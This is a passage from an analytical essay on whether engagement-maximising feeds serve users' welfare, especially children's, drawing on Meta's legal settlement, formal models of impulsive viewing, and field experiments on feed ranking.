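| Ranking | Average viewing per day | Measured harmful views per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minutes | 8 |
| B | 52 minutes | 3 |
| C | 40 minutes | 1 |

With no limit, the company picks A. With a limit of 4, it picks B and gives up eight minutes of viewing, and with a limit of 2, it has to pick C. No amount of extra viewing makes A acceptable under either limit, whereas with a negative weight in the value model, high enough engagement can outweigh a video's predicted harm.

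The formula also allows harm below the limit. At a limit of 4, the company chooses B over C to gain twelve minutes of engagement, although C shows children a third as many harmful videos. Defenders would say that speed limits involve the same compromise. That is a fair answer if the public sets the limit knowing how much harm it allows, but a weaker one if the company sets it.

The New Mexico judge reasoned similarly. He accepted Meta's comparison of itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but shouldn't close or take over. He refused to appoint a child safety monitor partly because the state hadn't specified what the monitor would measure (*Ĥ* in the formula) or what levels would be satisfactory (*τ*).

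Meta's agreement contains all three kinds of limit on π. Content rules keep teenagers in a "13+" setting by default. Other defaults include a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and parents can tighten some settings. Meta also promises to evaluate regularly how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, but its announcement gives no maximum rate, so the agreement restricts what the company may do without capping the resulting harm.

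Adults can agree on limits without agreeing on what a good childhood is. They can disagree about whether prank videos are worthwhile and still agree to keep self-harm videos rare. A company can also tighten its limits over time without changing its objective, as Meta did with beauty filters. Zuckerberg called removing the filters "paternalistic", and Meta compromised by letting people use many of them but not recommending them. By August 2026 the company was promising to block extreme makeup filters for teenagers, in addition to the cosmetic surgery filters it already blocked.

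### Harms outside the limits

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified against the company, objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". Newsday (2026) reports that he compared the daily limit to letting a child drink alcohol for only two hours, because the limit does not change what the app delivers.

The definition matters because the formula limits only the harms that are listed and detected. If the company's software detects only half of the harmful views, ranking B's true rate is 6 per 1,000, which exceeds the limit of 4 that it appears to meet. If lost sleep isn't on the list, and a certain kind of video keeps teenagers up late, maximising engagement will favour that kind of video.

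Poor detection is a real concern. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert on platform design, testified in New Mexico that Meta's public enforcement reports assess the company against its own ability to detect problems, so they don't show how common those problems are. Under the agreement, an independent auditor will assess how well the new safety features work, which should help. Defenders can fairly reply that any other objective would also need measurement and have blind spots. But engagement has a particular weakness, because some of the most likely harms, such as lost sleep and compulsive use, tend to come with more viewing.

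Companies have also resisted limits that would reduce engagement. George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team wanted to turn on break reminders by default for younger teenagers. Management refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", according to Ortutay's *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (2026). Teenagers could still turn the reminders on themselves, but Meta had correctly predicted that 99% wouldn't, according to *Measuring Risk* (2026) by KGI, an institute at Georgetown University. In mathematical terms, a limit like this is slack, because it barely changes the best available ranking.

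Meta made the reminders a default after it launched separate teen accounts in 2024, so the refusal wasn't permanent. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar blames the delay in such features on a culture fixed on user numbers, which he said made them "practically impossible to deliver". He and Volichenko are both critics who left the company, but Meta's own prediction about opt-in reminders fits their account. It suggests that someone who isn't responsible for engagement should have the power to set the limits.

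### Habit, and having nowhere else to go

Lanier asked Zuckerberg whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. According to the Daily Journal, Zuckerberg conceded this can happen but doubted it was happening on Instagram. After that concession, he needed evidence about Instagram's users, because he could no longer settle the matter with the general rule that people do more of what they value. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) gives the usual reasons for doubt, which are that people may return "out of habit, compulsion, or lack of alternatives".

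A 2018 internal Meta presentation reported that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of people who joined at 20. This difference has several possible explanations, with very different implications for children's welfare. If retention is taken as revealed preference, Facebook would have been far more valuable to children below its minimum age than to young adults. But it could also be that habits formed at 11 last longer, or that an 11-year-old's friends were all in one place.

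Having nowhere else to go is the same problem that Castro and Pham raised about teenagers who miss out on plans if they leave. If a 16-year-old opens Instagram every day for the group chat, that is evidence that they value the chat, but very little evidence that they value the videos they see between messages. The experiments comparing ranked and chronological feeds partly address this problem, because users in both groups have the same friends on the platform. They show that the ranking itself brings people back, but not whether it does so by serving them better or by forming a stronger habit. Stray's concession is therefore best taken as he worded it, that users who stay for years are probably getting something, which is a much lower standard than getting the feed that is best for them.

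### Parents as supervisors

Perhaps a parent can tell whether a child values a platform or uses it out of habit, even if the child's behaviour doesn't show which. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) states, "Parents know their teens best and should have the final say," and points out that parents can limit a teenager to 15 minutes a day. Under the agreement, parents can also turn off autoplay and require a non-personalised feed. This part of the defence is attractive because someone who knows the child can make the judgement about welfare that the formula leaves out, and families can reach different answers.

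Parents can't see the ranking, however. Meta promises them updates on how much their teenager uses the apps and alerts about suspicious accounts, but parents wouldn't learn from these that the system had begun to favour diet videos, or that it gives comments a high weight. The New Mexico judge agreed that parents, teachers and teenagers all have a part in keeping children safe, but found that Meta had hindered them by failing to give them adequate information. Parents can directly change the ranking only by requiring a non-personalised feed, and they have to decide whether to do so without knowing what the personalised feed was doing.

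Supervision may also do less than its advocates hope. Meta's internal Project MYST surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found no association between parental supervision and how attentive teenagers were to their own use, according to The American Bazaar. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) reported that the study, which the University of Chicago worked on, also found that teenagers who had been through stressful events were less able to regulate their use. A survey like this can't establish that supervision fails, because parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling, which would hide any benefit.

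Giving parents the final say can also work against the isolated teenagers who gain most from recommendations. If the parents of the 15-year-old in the small town disapprove of gay people, letting them switch off the personalised feed could cut their child off from the community that the feed helped the child find.

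## The case that engagement is a poor proxy for anyone's welfare

The defence of engagement assumes that people do more of what they value. Economists and computer scientists have challenged this assumption. If they are right, engagement is a doubtful objective even for platforms serving adults, who can delete the app at any time.

Most of these critics accept that engagement and welfare are correlated. A video that someone watches to the end is probably better for them, on average, than one they skip after two seconds. Their objection concerns what happens when software searches millions of videos for the few with the highest predicted engagement.

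### What maximising does to a correlation

The British economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. The popular version of his warning, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose that the time a person spends on a video depends on its value, meaning what the person gains from it, and its pull, meaning how hard it is to stop watching. Across a random sample of videos, watching time and value rise together. The longest-watched video out of ten will probably be decent on both counts, but the longest-watched out of ten million will be extreme in whichever of the two varies more widely. Pull may vary more, because there is presumably a limit to the good that a one-minute video can do. If it does, the longest-watched video will have enormous pull and middling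 value. The correlation between watching time and value holds across all videos, but the user sees only those at the top of the list. Creators then make the problem worse by adapting to the target, as YouTube's uploaders did with misleading thumbnails.

Still, watching time can remain correlated with value even when a platform ranks by it. If pull were harmless and independent of value, and both followed the same bell curve, half of the extra watching time at the top of the list would reflect extra value. Ranking by watching time would then help users, though less than one would expect from the figures. So besides citing Goodhart's law, critics have to show that extreme pull is more common than extreme value, or that pull harms the user.

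### One user, two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which content that draws users in can leave them worse off. It starts with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

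In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. A visit to the platform then goes as follows:

1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, by weighing what it expects to gain from the visit against what it expects to lose.
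2. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v̄* on average and costs *W*, the worth of the time elsewhere. After each item its interest continues with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.
3. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability *p* an item appeals to it, and the user moves straight on to the next one. The reflective self can leave only when the impulsive self lets an item pass.
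4. Once the reflective self has had enough, the session therefore drags on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs *W* and gives nothing back.

Adding the two phases gives the expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected net value to the reflective self, *S*:

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the content's "span" and *p* its "moreishness", the pull described in the previous example.

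If an item is worth 3, the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, *q* is 0.8 and there is no pull, the user watches 5 items for a net value of 10. One redesign raises *q* to 0.9 by finding material that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. This doubles the session to 10 items and the net value to 20. Another redesign leaves *q* alone and raises the pull, *p*, to five-sixths. The session again doubles to 10 items, but the net value falls to 5. An A/B test that measured session length would score the two redesigns as equally successful.

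The company in this model wants its users to be happy and goes wrong only because it infers happiness from behaviour. Zuckerberg could therefore have been sincere when he told the Los Angeles jury that people do more of what is valuable, and Instagram could still be showing users content that they find hard to resist but don't value.

The formulas also show how a proxy can work for years and then fail. Content with more pull is often more enjoyable, so suppose an item's worth rises with its pull, from 3 to a maximum of 3.8, and everything else stays the same.

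| Pull (*p*) | Items per session | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 0.93 | about 19 | 0 |

A company that began at the top of this table and tested small changes would find users staying longer and feeling better for it. It would conclude that engagement tracks welfare, which is true up to a pull of 0.5. If it kept increasing the pull, it would end at the bottom row, where sessions are longest and the user gets nothing from them. With any more pull, the reflective self refuses to open the app and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to people who quit "cold turkey", often after being among the heaviest users.

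Retention is a better proxy for welfare than session length. The reflective self decides to open the app, so a user who keeps returning must expect to gain something. Jonathan Stray conceded about as much. But this guarantees an actual gain only if users correctly predict how their sessions will go. Someone who opens the app intending to stay for five minutes and reliably stays for forty could keep returning even though it leaves them worse off.

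Engagement can be a poor measure of welfare even when users don't act on impulse, if longer content replaces better content. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a string of instructional videos where one short one would have done. But they also prove that maximising engagement is close to ideal if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A catalogue of school lessons might meet both conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news with pranks and football highlights almost certainly fails the second. A company could test its own content by asking users how they feel after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching.

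In a later model, from *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), an extra recommendation can leave a user worse off, because a tempting item may draw them away from a more enriching one they would otherwise have picked. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) asks whether users can teach the algorithm what they really want. Suppose someone opens a music app at work to hear something calm, but livelier songs keep them listening longer. If they open the app whatever it plays, an algorithm that learns from listening time has no incentive to play calm music. To change that, they have to forgo some sessions, including ones they would have been glad of.

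### Lost value without lost self-control

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who never act on impulse and always choose the option they value most. Maximising engagement still serves the users in this model badly.

In the model, the platform shows two items on each visit, and the user picks one or leaves. Popular items have the same moderate value for everyone, apart from some random variation. Niche items have a high value for a small fraction of users and a slightly negative value for the rest. If 1 in 100 users are fans of a niche item, it is worth 99 to each of them and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero. The platform can't tell in advance who the fans are, but it can learn from what people choose. Engagement is the number of visits on which a user picks something, and utility is how much those choices are worth to the user.

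With popular items worth 1, a user who sees two of them picks one on about 84% of visits. Identifying a fan of niche items can raise that person's rate to 100% at most, while testing for fans slightly lowers the rate among the other 99 users. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. A fan values a niche item far more than a popular one, but choosing either adds one to the engagement count.

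Their alternative starts by showing one niche item and one popular item. If the user's choices suggest a taste for niche items, it keeps offering them, and otherwise it switches to popular ones. It does this without measuring utility. For a patient platform, which counts each visit as worth 99% of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. For a platform that values only the current visit, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%.

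The 53% gain is an average over all users, but all of it goes to the fans, while everyone else briefly sees a slightly worse screen. The model also assumes that the rarer the fans are, the more they love their niche, and this assumption accounts for much of the result. Besbes and colleagues ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that knew nothing about that spread beforehand. When fans were few, they again found large gains in utility for a very small loss of engagement. Real recommenders can also identify some fans by comparing them with similar users, without testing each one. I expect the gain on a real platform to be much smaller, but the asymmetry is plausible because wherever engagement has a smooth peak, a small step away from it barely reduces engagement but can change welfare a good deal.

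This complicates the best argument for ranking a minor's feed by behaviour, which was that it can help a teenager with a rare illness find others like them. A platform does need to observe what people choose to make that match, but one that optimises only for engagement may have little reason to look for it.

### Sixty minutes against thirty-five

Suppose that feed X holds a user for 60 minutes, of which the user endorses 20 on reflection and regrets 40. Feed Y holds the same user for 35 minutes, of which they endorse 30 and regret 5. Let a regretted minute cost half as much as an endorsed minute is worth:

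- Feed X: 20 − (0.5 × 40) = 0
- Feed Y: 30 − (0.5 × 5) = 27.5

A company that ranks by time spent picks X, and its users get nothing on balance from the hour.

The penalty of one half for each regretted minute is arbitrary, but the result hardly depends on it. If regretted minutes count for nothing, Y still wins by 30 to 20. Choosing by time spent gives the better feed only if regretted minutes do users more than two-sevenths as much good as the minutes they endorse. That could be true, since someone who is worn out may get real rest from an hour they later call wasted. But anyone who defends time spent this way is relying on a claim about what is good for users, rather than on users' own judgement.

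### Changing what users want

A system can also raise engagement by changing the user's tastes. Imagine a woman who watches 30 minutes of woodworking videos a day. Her feed could keep showing her woodworking, or it could mix in celebrity gossip. The gossip mildly annoys her at first, so her viewing drops to 25 minutes a day for three months. By then she has acquired a taste for it, and she watches for 50 minutes a day. Over 360 days, she would spend 180 hours on the woodworking feed and about 262 hours on the one with gossip.

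A system recommends woodworking if it maximises this week's viewing, but switches to gossip if it maximises the year's. Longer tests, a sensible remedy for clickbait, therefore make this problem worse. Nobody at the company has to intend this. If managers keep whichever changes raised use after a year, they will keep the switch to gossip without asking why it worked.

If a feed changes a child's tastes over a year, it is hard to say whether it has wronged her. She may be glad in December of a change she would have refused in January. A friend who drags someone to the opera until they like it has done much the same thing. The argument against engagement is only that once a feed has produced a taste, the extra viewing can't count as evidence that acquiring the taste was good for her. This argument doesn't require a ban on influence.

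Some evidence suggests that feeds change their users, though none of it covers this whole process. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier tests on Meta's platforms had found no political effects, and a change in political opinions is not the same as a change in taste in videos.

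Viewing today can also increase demand tomorrow more directly, by forming a habit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that after people cut their social media use for three weeks, they kept using it less for weeks. It adds that a habit isn't harmful in itself, since it may reflect learning or an investment that pays off later.

Solheim and Wang (2026) describe a more troubling kind of steering in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*. In an earlier field experiment, they found that algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who had shown an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies. The finding concerns what these users saw and leaves open whether they came to want it.

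### What adults say about their feeds

The detailed results of the Twitter audit are less favourable to the algorithm than users' slight preference for it, which defenders can cite. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* studied 806 adult Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

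When users were asked whether they wanted the tweets they saw, the algorithm's tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. Its political tweets scored 0.18 lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but it had almost no effect on whether they wanted what they got. The algorithm also picked angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling angrier (by 0.27), although it made them slightly happier as well.

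The researchers also re-sorted each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less hostile to political opponents overall, but mostly because it dropped tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. People can sincerely want a feed that flatters their own side, so a feed that follows their stated wishes may suit them better but do society little good.

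Newer work on X finds a wider gap. According to Stanford University (2026), research there showed a fundamental mismatch between the content of the "For You" feed and the personal values its users profess. The research was published as *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). A related study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds ranked by users' chosen values with feeds ranked by engagement. The average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means reversed order. For individual feeds it ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so the two rankings agreed fairly well for some people. A low correlation shows that the feeds differ, but it doesn't establish that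 people would be better off with the one that matches their values.

### What adults do when they can limit themselves

All of that evidence is self-reported. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues is stronger because it compared people's behaviour with their own earlier plans. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

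The researchers paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is the evidence of habit mentioned above.

Another group got a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. They weren't paid to use it, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People can already close an app themselves, so those willing to pay for a tool that blocks it probably expect to have trouble doing so.

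Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results. They estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. If those are the minutes participants regret, the average participant endorsed about 69% of their time, compared with a third for feed X and 86% for feed Y. This excess use varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%.

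These figures count against treating time spent as a measure of value, but they don't prove that social media is bad for adults on the whole. The researchers estimate that the excess costs all American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Cutting back also did little for mood. The paid group's overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

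The experiment measured how long people used the apps, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications or boredom. It took place before short videos dominated most feeds. The participants, whose average age was 34, had volunteered through Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits. Results for those under 30 were similar, but no one under 18 took part.

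### What happens when the ranking changes

Field trials so far give only weak support for the idea that replacing engagement ranking makes people better off. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking, including one that moved up posts showing qualities such as curiosity or compassion and another that added news from credible outlets.

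When they pooled all five rankings, they found that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between party supporters eased slightly. So the alternative rankings barely affected engagement, as one would expect from Besbes and colleagues. But well-being didn't change, and people reported slightly more bad experiences. However, most of these rankings were designed to reduce political hostility rather than to benefit the user, and they ran only on desktop computers.

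A two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky had a somewhat more encouraging result. It compared a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, and a feed that played down toxic posts and people who post constantly. The third feed cut exposure to toxic posts without spoiling people's enjoyment of the platform (Northwestern University, *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, 2026).

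Toxic posts increase engagement and are unpleasant by definition, but hiding them worsened users' mental health in one experiment. They may therefore be a poor example of engagement without value. ProMarket's *how toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) reports the engagement effect from a field experiment with 742 users. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) studied 664 adults on Facebook, X and Reddit, using software that hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect.

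The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose more than any other possible cause the researchers measured. The damage was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics instead of friends. Users can learn about people they know even from a rude argument between them. Engagement apparently reflected something of value here that the researchers' definition of bad content did not account for. One trial of this size shouldn't settle the matter, but it is a serious reason to doubt that anyone can tell by looking at a post whether it is valuable or merely engaging.

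### Whether reflective answers are any better

Defenders of engagement can argue that if outsiders misjudge what is good for users, users may misjudge it too when they answer a questionnaire. They may say they want things because it makes them look good, or fail to notice how a feed affects them. The toxicity trial supports the second worry, since people who had posts hidden from their feeds were no more likely than the control group to report that their experience had changed.

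How people are asked what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described their ideal feed in an interview and others filled in a structured form. People preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. They preferred the form-based feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, a difference too small to establish a preference. If the researchers had tried only the form, they might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

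Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the temptation to look good by asking 20 young American adults to put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants rated the feeds they made as more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement. I doubt this removes the problem, because people may well be more high-minded for someone else than for themselves. The study also included only people who had engaged with poorer material than they said they wanted, so it can't show how common that gap is.

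The best answer to the defenders relies on people's behaviour rather than on questionnaires. The people who set limits on their apps would have paid to keep them. Anyone who thinks that choices show what people value has to count the choice to set limits along with the scrolling, and the two conflict. Their use also stayed lower for the full twelve weeks, so the limits were more than a passing resolution.

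Whether a recommender should follow a person's reflective or impulsive choices is partly a philosophical question. *Recommendation and Temptation* argues that siding with the reflective self isn't really paternalism, because any recommender has to serve one self or the other, and a person choosing in advance would pick the system that helps them reach their goals. But the self that chooses in advance is the reflective one, so its preference for that system is almost guaranteed and doesn't prove that it is always right. Someone who plans to spend an evening reading a Russian novel and ends up watching football may have made the mistake when planning.

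The case against engagement can hold even if users' reflective answers are sometimes wrong. In the example of feeds X and Y, some of the minutes users regret may really have been as good as the ones they endorse. If users are wrong about half of the minutes they regret, X nets 30 and Y nets 31.25, so Y is still slightly ahead. X overtakes Y only when they are wrong about more than 52%. With less lopsided feeds, the threshold would be different and might be much lower.

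In December 2025, Solheim and Wang registered an experiment that bears on how far such answers can be trusted. They planned to ask at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 how much they would pay to keep certain kinds of video, including weight-loss videos, out of a feed. They would act on a small fraction of the answers to give participants a reason to be truthful. The women would then scroll through a simulated feed for ten minutes and could skip any video. If those who had offered money to avoid weight-loss videos watched them anyway and felt worse afterwards, it would be hard to argue that watching time was a better guide to their welfare than their answers. The registry lists no results so far.

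## The case that children's feeds need a different standard

Adults who regret an evening of scrolling can set a limit for the next day, and critics of engagement maximisation treat that limit as better evidence of what those adults value than the scrolling. A six-year-old can't provide this kind of evidence. Children are therefore a harder case than adults for the critics as well as the defenders, because ranking a feed by what a child would want on reflection assumes that the child has a settled view.

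If the critics are right that engagement is a poor objective for adults, it is a poor objective for everyone, and minors need no special rule. A separate standard has to rest on a relevant difference between minors and adults, and writers on childhood point to five. Children's choices may lack the authority to settle what is good for them, their tastes are still forming, their self-control is still developing, they never really agreed to the platforms' terms, and international law gives them rights of their own.

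### Whether choosing something makes it good for a child

The argument from authority runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's choices can justify a ranking either as evidence of what is good for that person or because people are entitled to decide for themselves.
2. Children's choices are less reliable evidence than adults' choices.
3. Children are not yet entitled to decide for themselves to the same degree.
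4. So ranking a child's feed by the child's choices has less to justify it than ranking an adult's feed in the same way.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, never for their own good. He exempted children, who "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury". This exemption removes one objection to protecting children, but it has little bearing on feeds, since a company that changes its ranking formula isn't compelling anyone. Mill also extended the exemption to "backward states of society" and defended despotism over "barbarians" if it improves them. People in power find it easy to classify others as immature, so the case for treating children differently should specify what they are thought to lack.

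Tamar Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, describes treating someone like a child as treating her choices as "not quite her own to make", and asks what could justify this. The usual answer is that children choose badly. In 1980 Howard Cohen, who argued for equal rights for children, objected that people who choose badly need advisers, much as adults hire lawyers, and that advisers may offer help but not impose it. Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood*, agrees that poor judgement alone doesn't entitle anyone to overrule a child. She argues instead that children can't yet make choices, good or bad, that are fully their own. Following Kant, she thinks an adult can step back from an impulse, decide whether to act on it and answer for the decision, while a child is still building the standpoint needed to do this. Adults should therefore listen to children's opinions but keep the final say.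 For example, a father can let his two-year-old choose her pyjamas but step in if she picks a pair too thin for a cold night.

An engagement-ranked feed selects videos based on behaviour that has even less authority than a child's opinion. Lingering on a video for nine seconds is close to pure impulse, and Schapiro argues that an impulse is only a proposal, which someone still has to accept or reject. That doesn't entitle the company to decide instead. Schapiro holds that adults' rule over children is no better in itself than rule by instinct, and that adults earn their authority by protecting children's interests and helping them learn to govern themselves. A company that overrode a child's clicks to sell more advertisements would not earn that authority, so its control would be no more legitimate than control by the child's impulses.

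Skelton (2015), in *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, reaches a similar conclusion from theories of welfare. The theory closest to revealed preference is that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. It suits adults because it respects their authority over their own lives. Skelton argues that a young child has no such authority and too few desires to cover everything that matters to her. Asking what she would want if fully informed doesn't help, because informing her that thoroughly would turn her into an adult. This is a serious problem for proposals to replace a young child's clicks with her reflective preferences.

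Skelton thinks a young child fares well when she is happy in something worth being happy about, such as play, a loving relationship or intellectual activity. He compares two equally happy afternoons, one spent actively with friends and the other passively watching television, and stipulates that neither will do more for the child's later happiness. He expects people to think the afternoon with friends is still better for her. If they are right, two hours of autoplay could be as much fun as the child reports and still be worse for her than two equally happy hours with friends. People may think this partly because they find it hard to ignore later benefits, despite the stipulation. Skelton still considers happiness necessary, so a feed of worthy videos that bored the child would do her no good.

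Skelton reports in *Children and Well-Being* that philosophers who write about children's welfare agree that it includes something beyond the child's own attitudes, but disagree about what. Samantha Brennan's list includes unstructured imaginative play and time outdoors, while Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift include being carefree. Skelton acknowledges that his own view seems to imply that a child gains nothing from enjoying sunshine on her face, because basking isn't one of the activities it counts as worthy. He suggests that such joys might add a little welfare, though not the highest kind. A silly video could be good for a child in the same small way, which is a reason not to treat every minute that doesn't improve the child as wasted.

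The argument from authority is strong for a six-year-old. By 12, children have considered opinions about some things, such as which friends to trust, but probably few about how to spend a year of afternoons. Skelton confines his 2015 theory to young children because the average 16-year-old has very little in common with the average two-year-old. A 16-year-old who has become a vegetarian on principle seems able to make a choice of her own. Schapiro draws a single basic line between children and adults. *What is a child*, a commentary from PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, questions whether the unified self she describes develops on a schedule that matches that line.

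### A feed that helps to make the tastes it measures

The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that children have a right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that he meant "autonomy rights in escrow", which adults hold in trust until the child is old enough to use them. For example, someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates her right to walk where she likes, years before she could have used it.

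Three premises connect this to feeds. Children have an interest in growing up with a fair range of tastes and ways of living still open to them. A feed that shows them more of what they have already responded to can narrow that range. As with adults, clicks that result from the narrowing can't show that it was good for the child.

A model known as Pólya's urn shows how little the child has to contribute. Take a child who likes drawing videos and prank videos equally and watches whatever appears. The feed starts with one past view of each kind and picks each new video in proportion to past views, so if *m* of the *n* views so far were pranks,

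$$P(\text{next video is a prank})=\frac{m}{n}$$

After 100 new videos, every number of pranks from 0 to 100 is equally likely. There is about a 22% chance that at least 90 of the 100 videos are of one kind, which would look like a strong preference even if the child has none. Real systems try out other topics and learn from similar users, so chance alone would rarely produce such an extreme result. But if children grow to like what is familiar, they can develop the preference that the system wrongly inferred.

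The woman in the earlier example, whose feed gave her a taste for celebrity gossip, could compare it with her love of woodworking. Younger children have fewer established tastes, and they experiment more. Schapiro thinks children develop a self partly by trying on different selves in play. A 12-year-old who watches bodybuilding videos for a week may be doing this, but a system that ranks by past behaviour will then show more of them.

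Leavy warned that recommenders could change children's interests, and worries most about adolescents, who get smartphones at increasingly early ages and use them with little adult oversight. Technology companies can try to hire a more diverse staff, but they can't hire 13-year-olds, so adolescents also have no part in designing the systems.

Every upbringing closes off some futures, however. Years of violin practice may prevent a child from becoming a good footballer, but few people would say this violates her rights. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that no distinctive right of this kind exists, and that any sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. If so, critics of feeds have to show that narrowing a child's tastes is bad for her, not just that it removes options. They might do better to compare the reasons for the narrowing.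 A parent who insists on the violin can usually give a reason that concerns the child, whereas an engagement-ranked feed favours prank videos because they held her attention.

Defenders of engagement can reply that Feinberg also wanted adults to encourage a child's natural tendencies. A system that learns from behaviour might discover a fascination with insects that no parent or teacher had noticed. It could also introduce teenagers to ideas their parents would rather keep from them, and Feinberg's trustee presumably protects a child's future from her parents' choices as well as her own. The child's open future is therefore a reason to recommend a wide range of material. It is doubtful that a platform that maximises engagement would do this, because Besbes and colleagues found in their model that such a platform may never test for rare tastes.

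The case for a different standard is probably strongest at 12, when many children start to choose their own videos and friends and have few earlier interests to return to. Tastes are most malleable at six, but a six-year-old's crazes tend to pass, and parents still choose much of what she sees. A 16-year-old has more to compare a new taste with, but her political opinions and sense of who she is may still be unsettled, and these matter more than a taste for prank videos.

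### Self-control and reward

The developmental argument is that children find it harder than adults to stop watching, that engagement ranking favours whatever is hard to stop watching, and that the company mistakes the continued watching for enjoyment. Kleinberg and colleagues model this more precisely. They treat how hard a video is to stop watching as a property of the content, but it could also depend on the viewer.

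Keep their earlier example, in which an item is worth 3, the time spent on it is worth 1 elsewhere, and the reflective self stays interested for five items on average. Now show the same videos to an adult for whom the pull is 0.5 and a child for whom it is 0.8:

| Viewer | Items watched | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Child | 5 + 4 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

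The child watches 50% more than the adult but gets a third less from it. A company that judged by how much each one watched would conclude that it was serving the child better.

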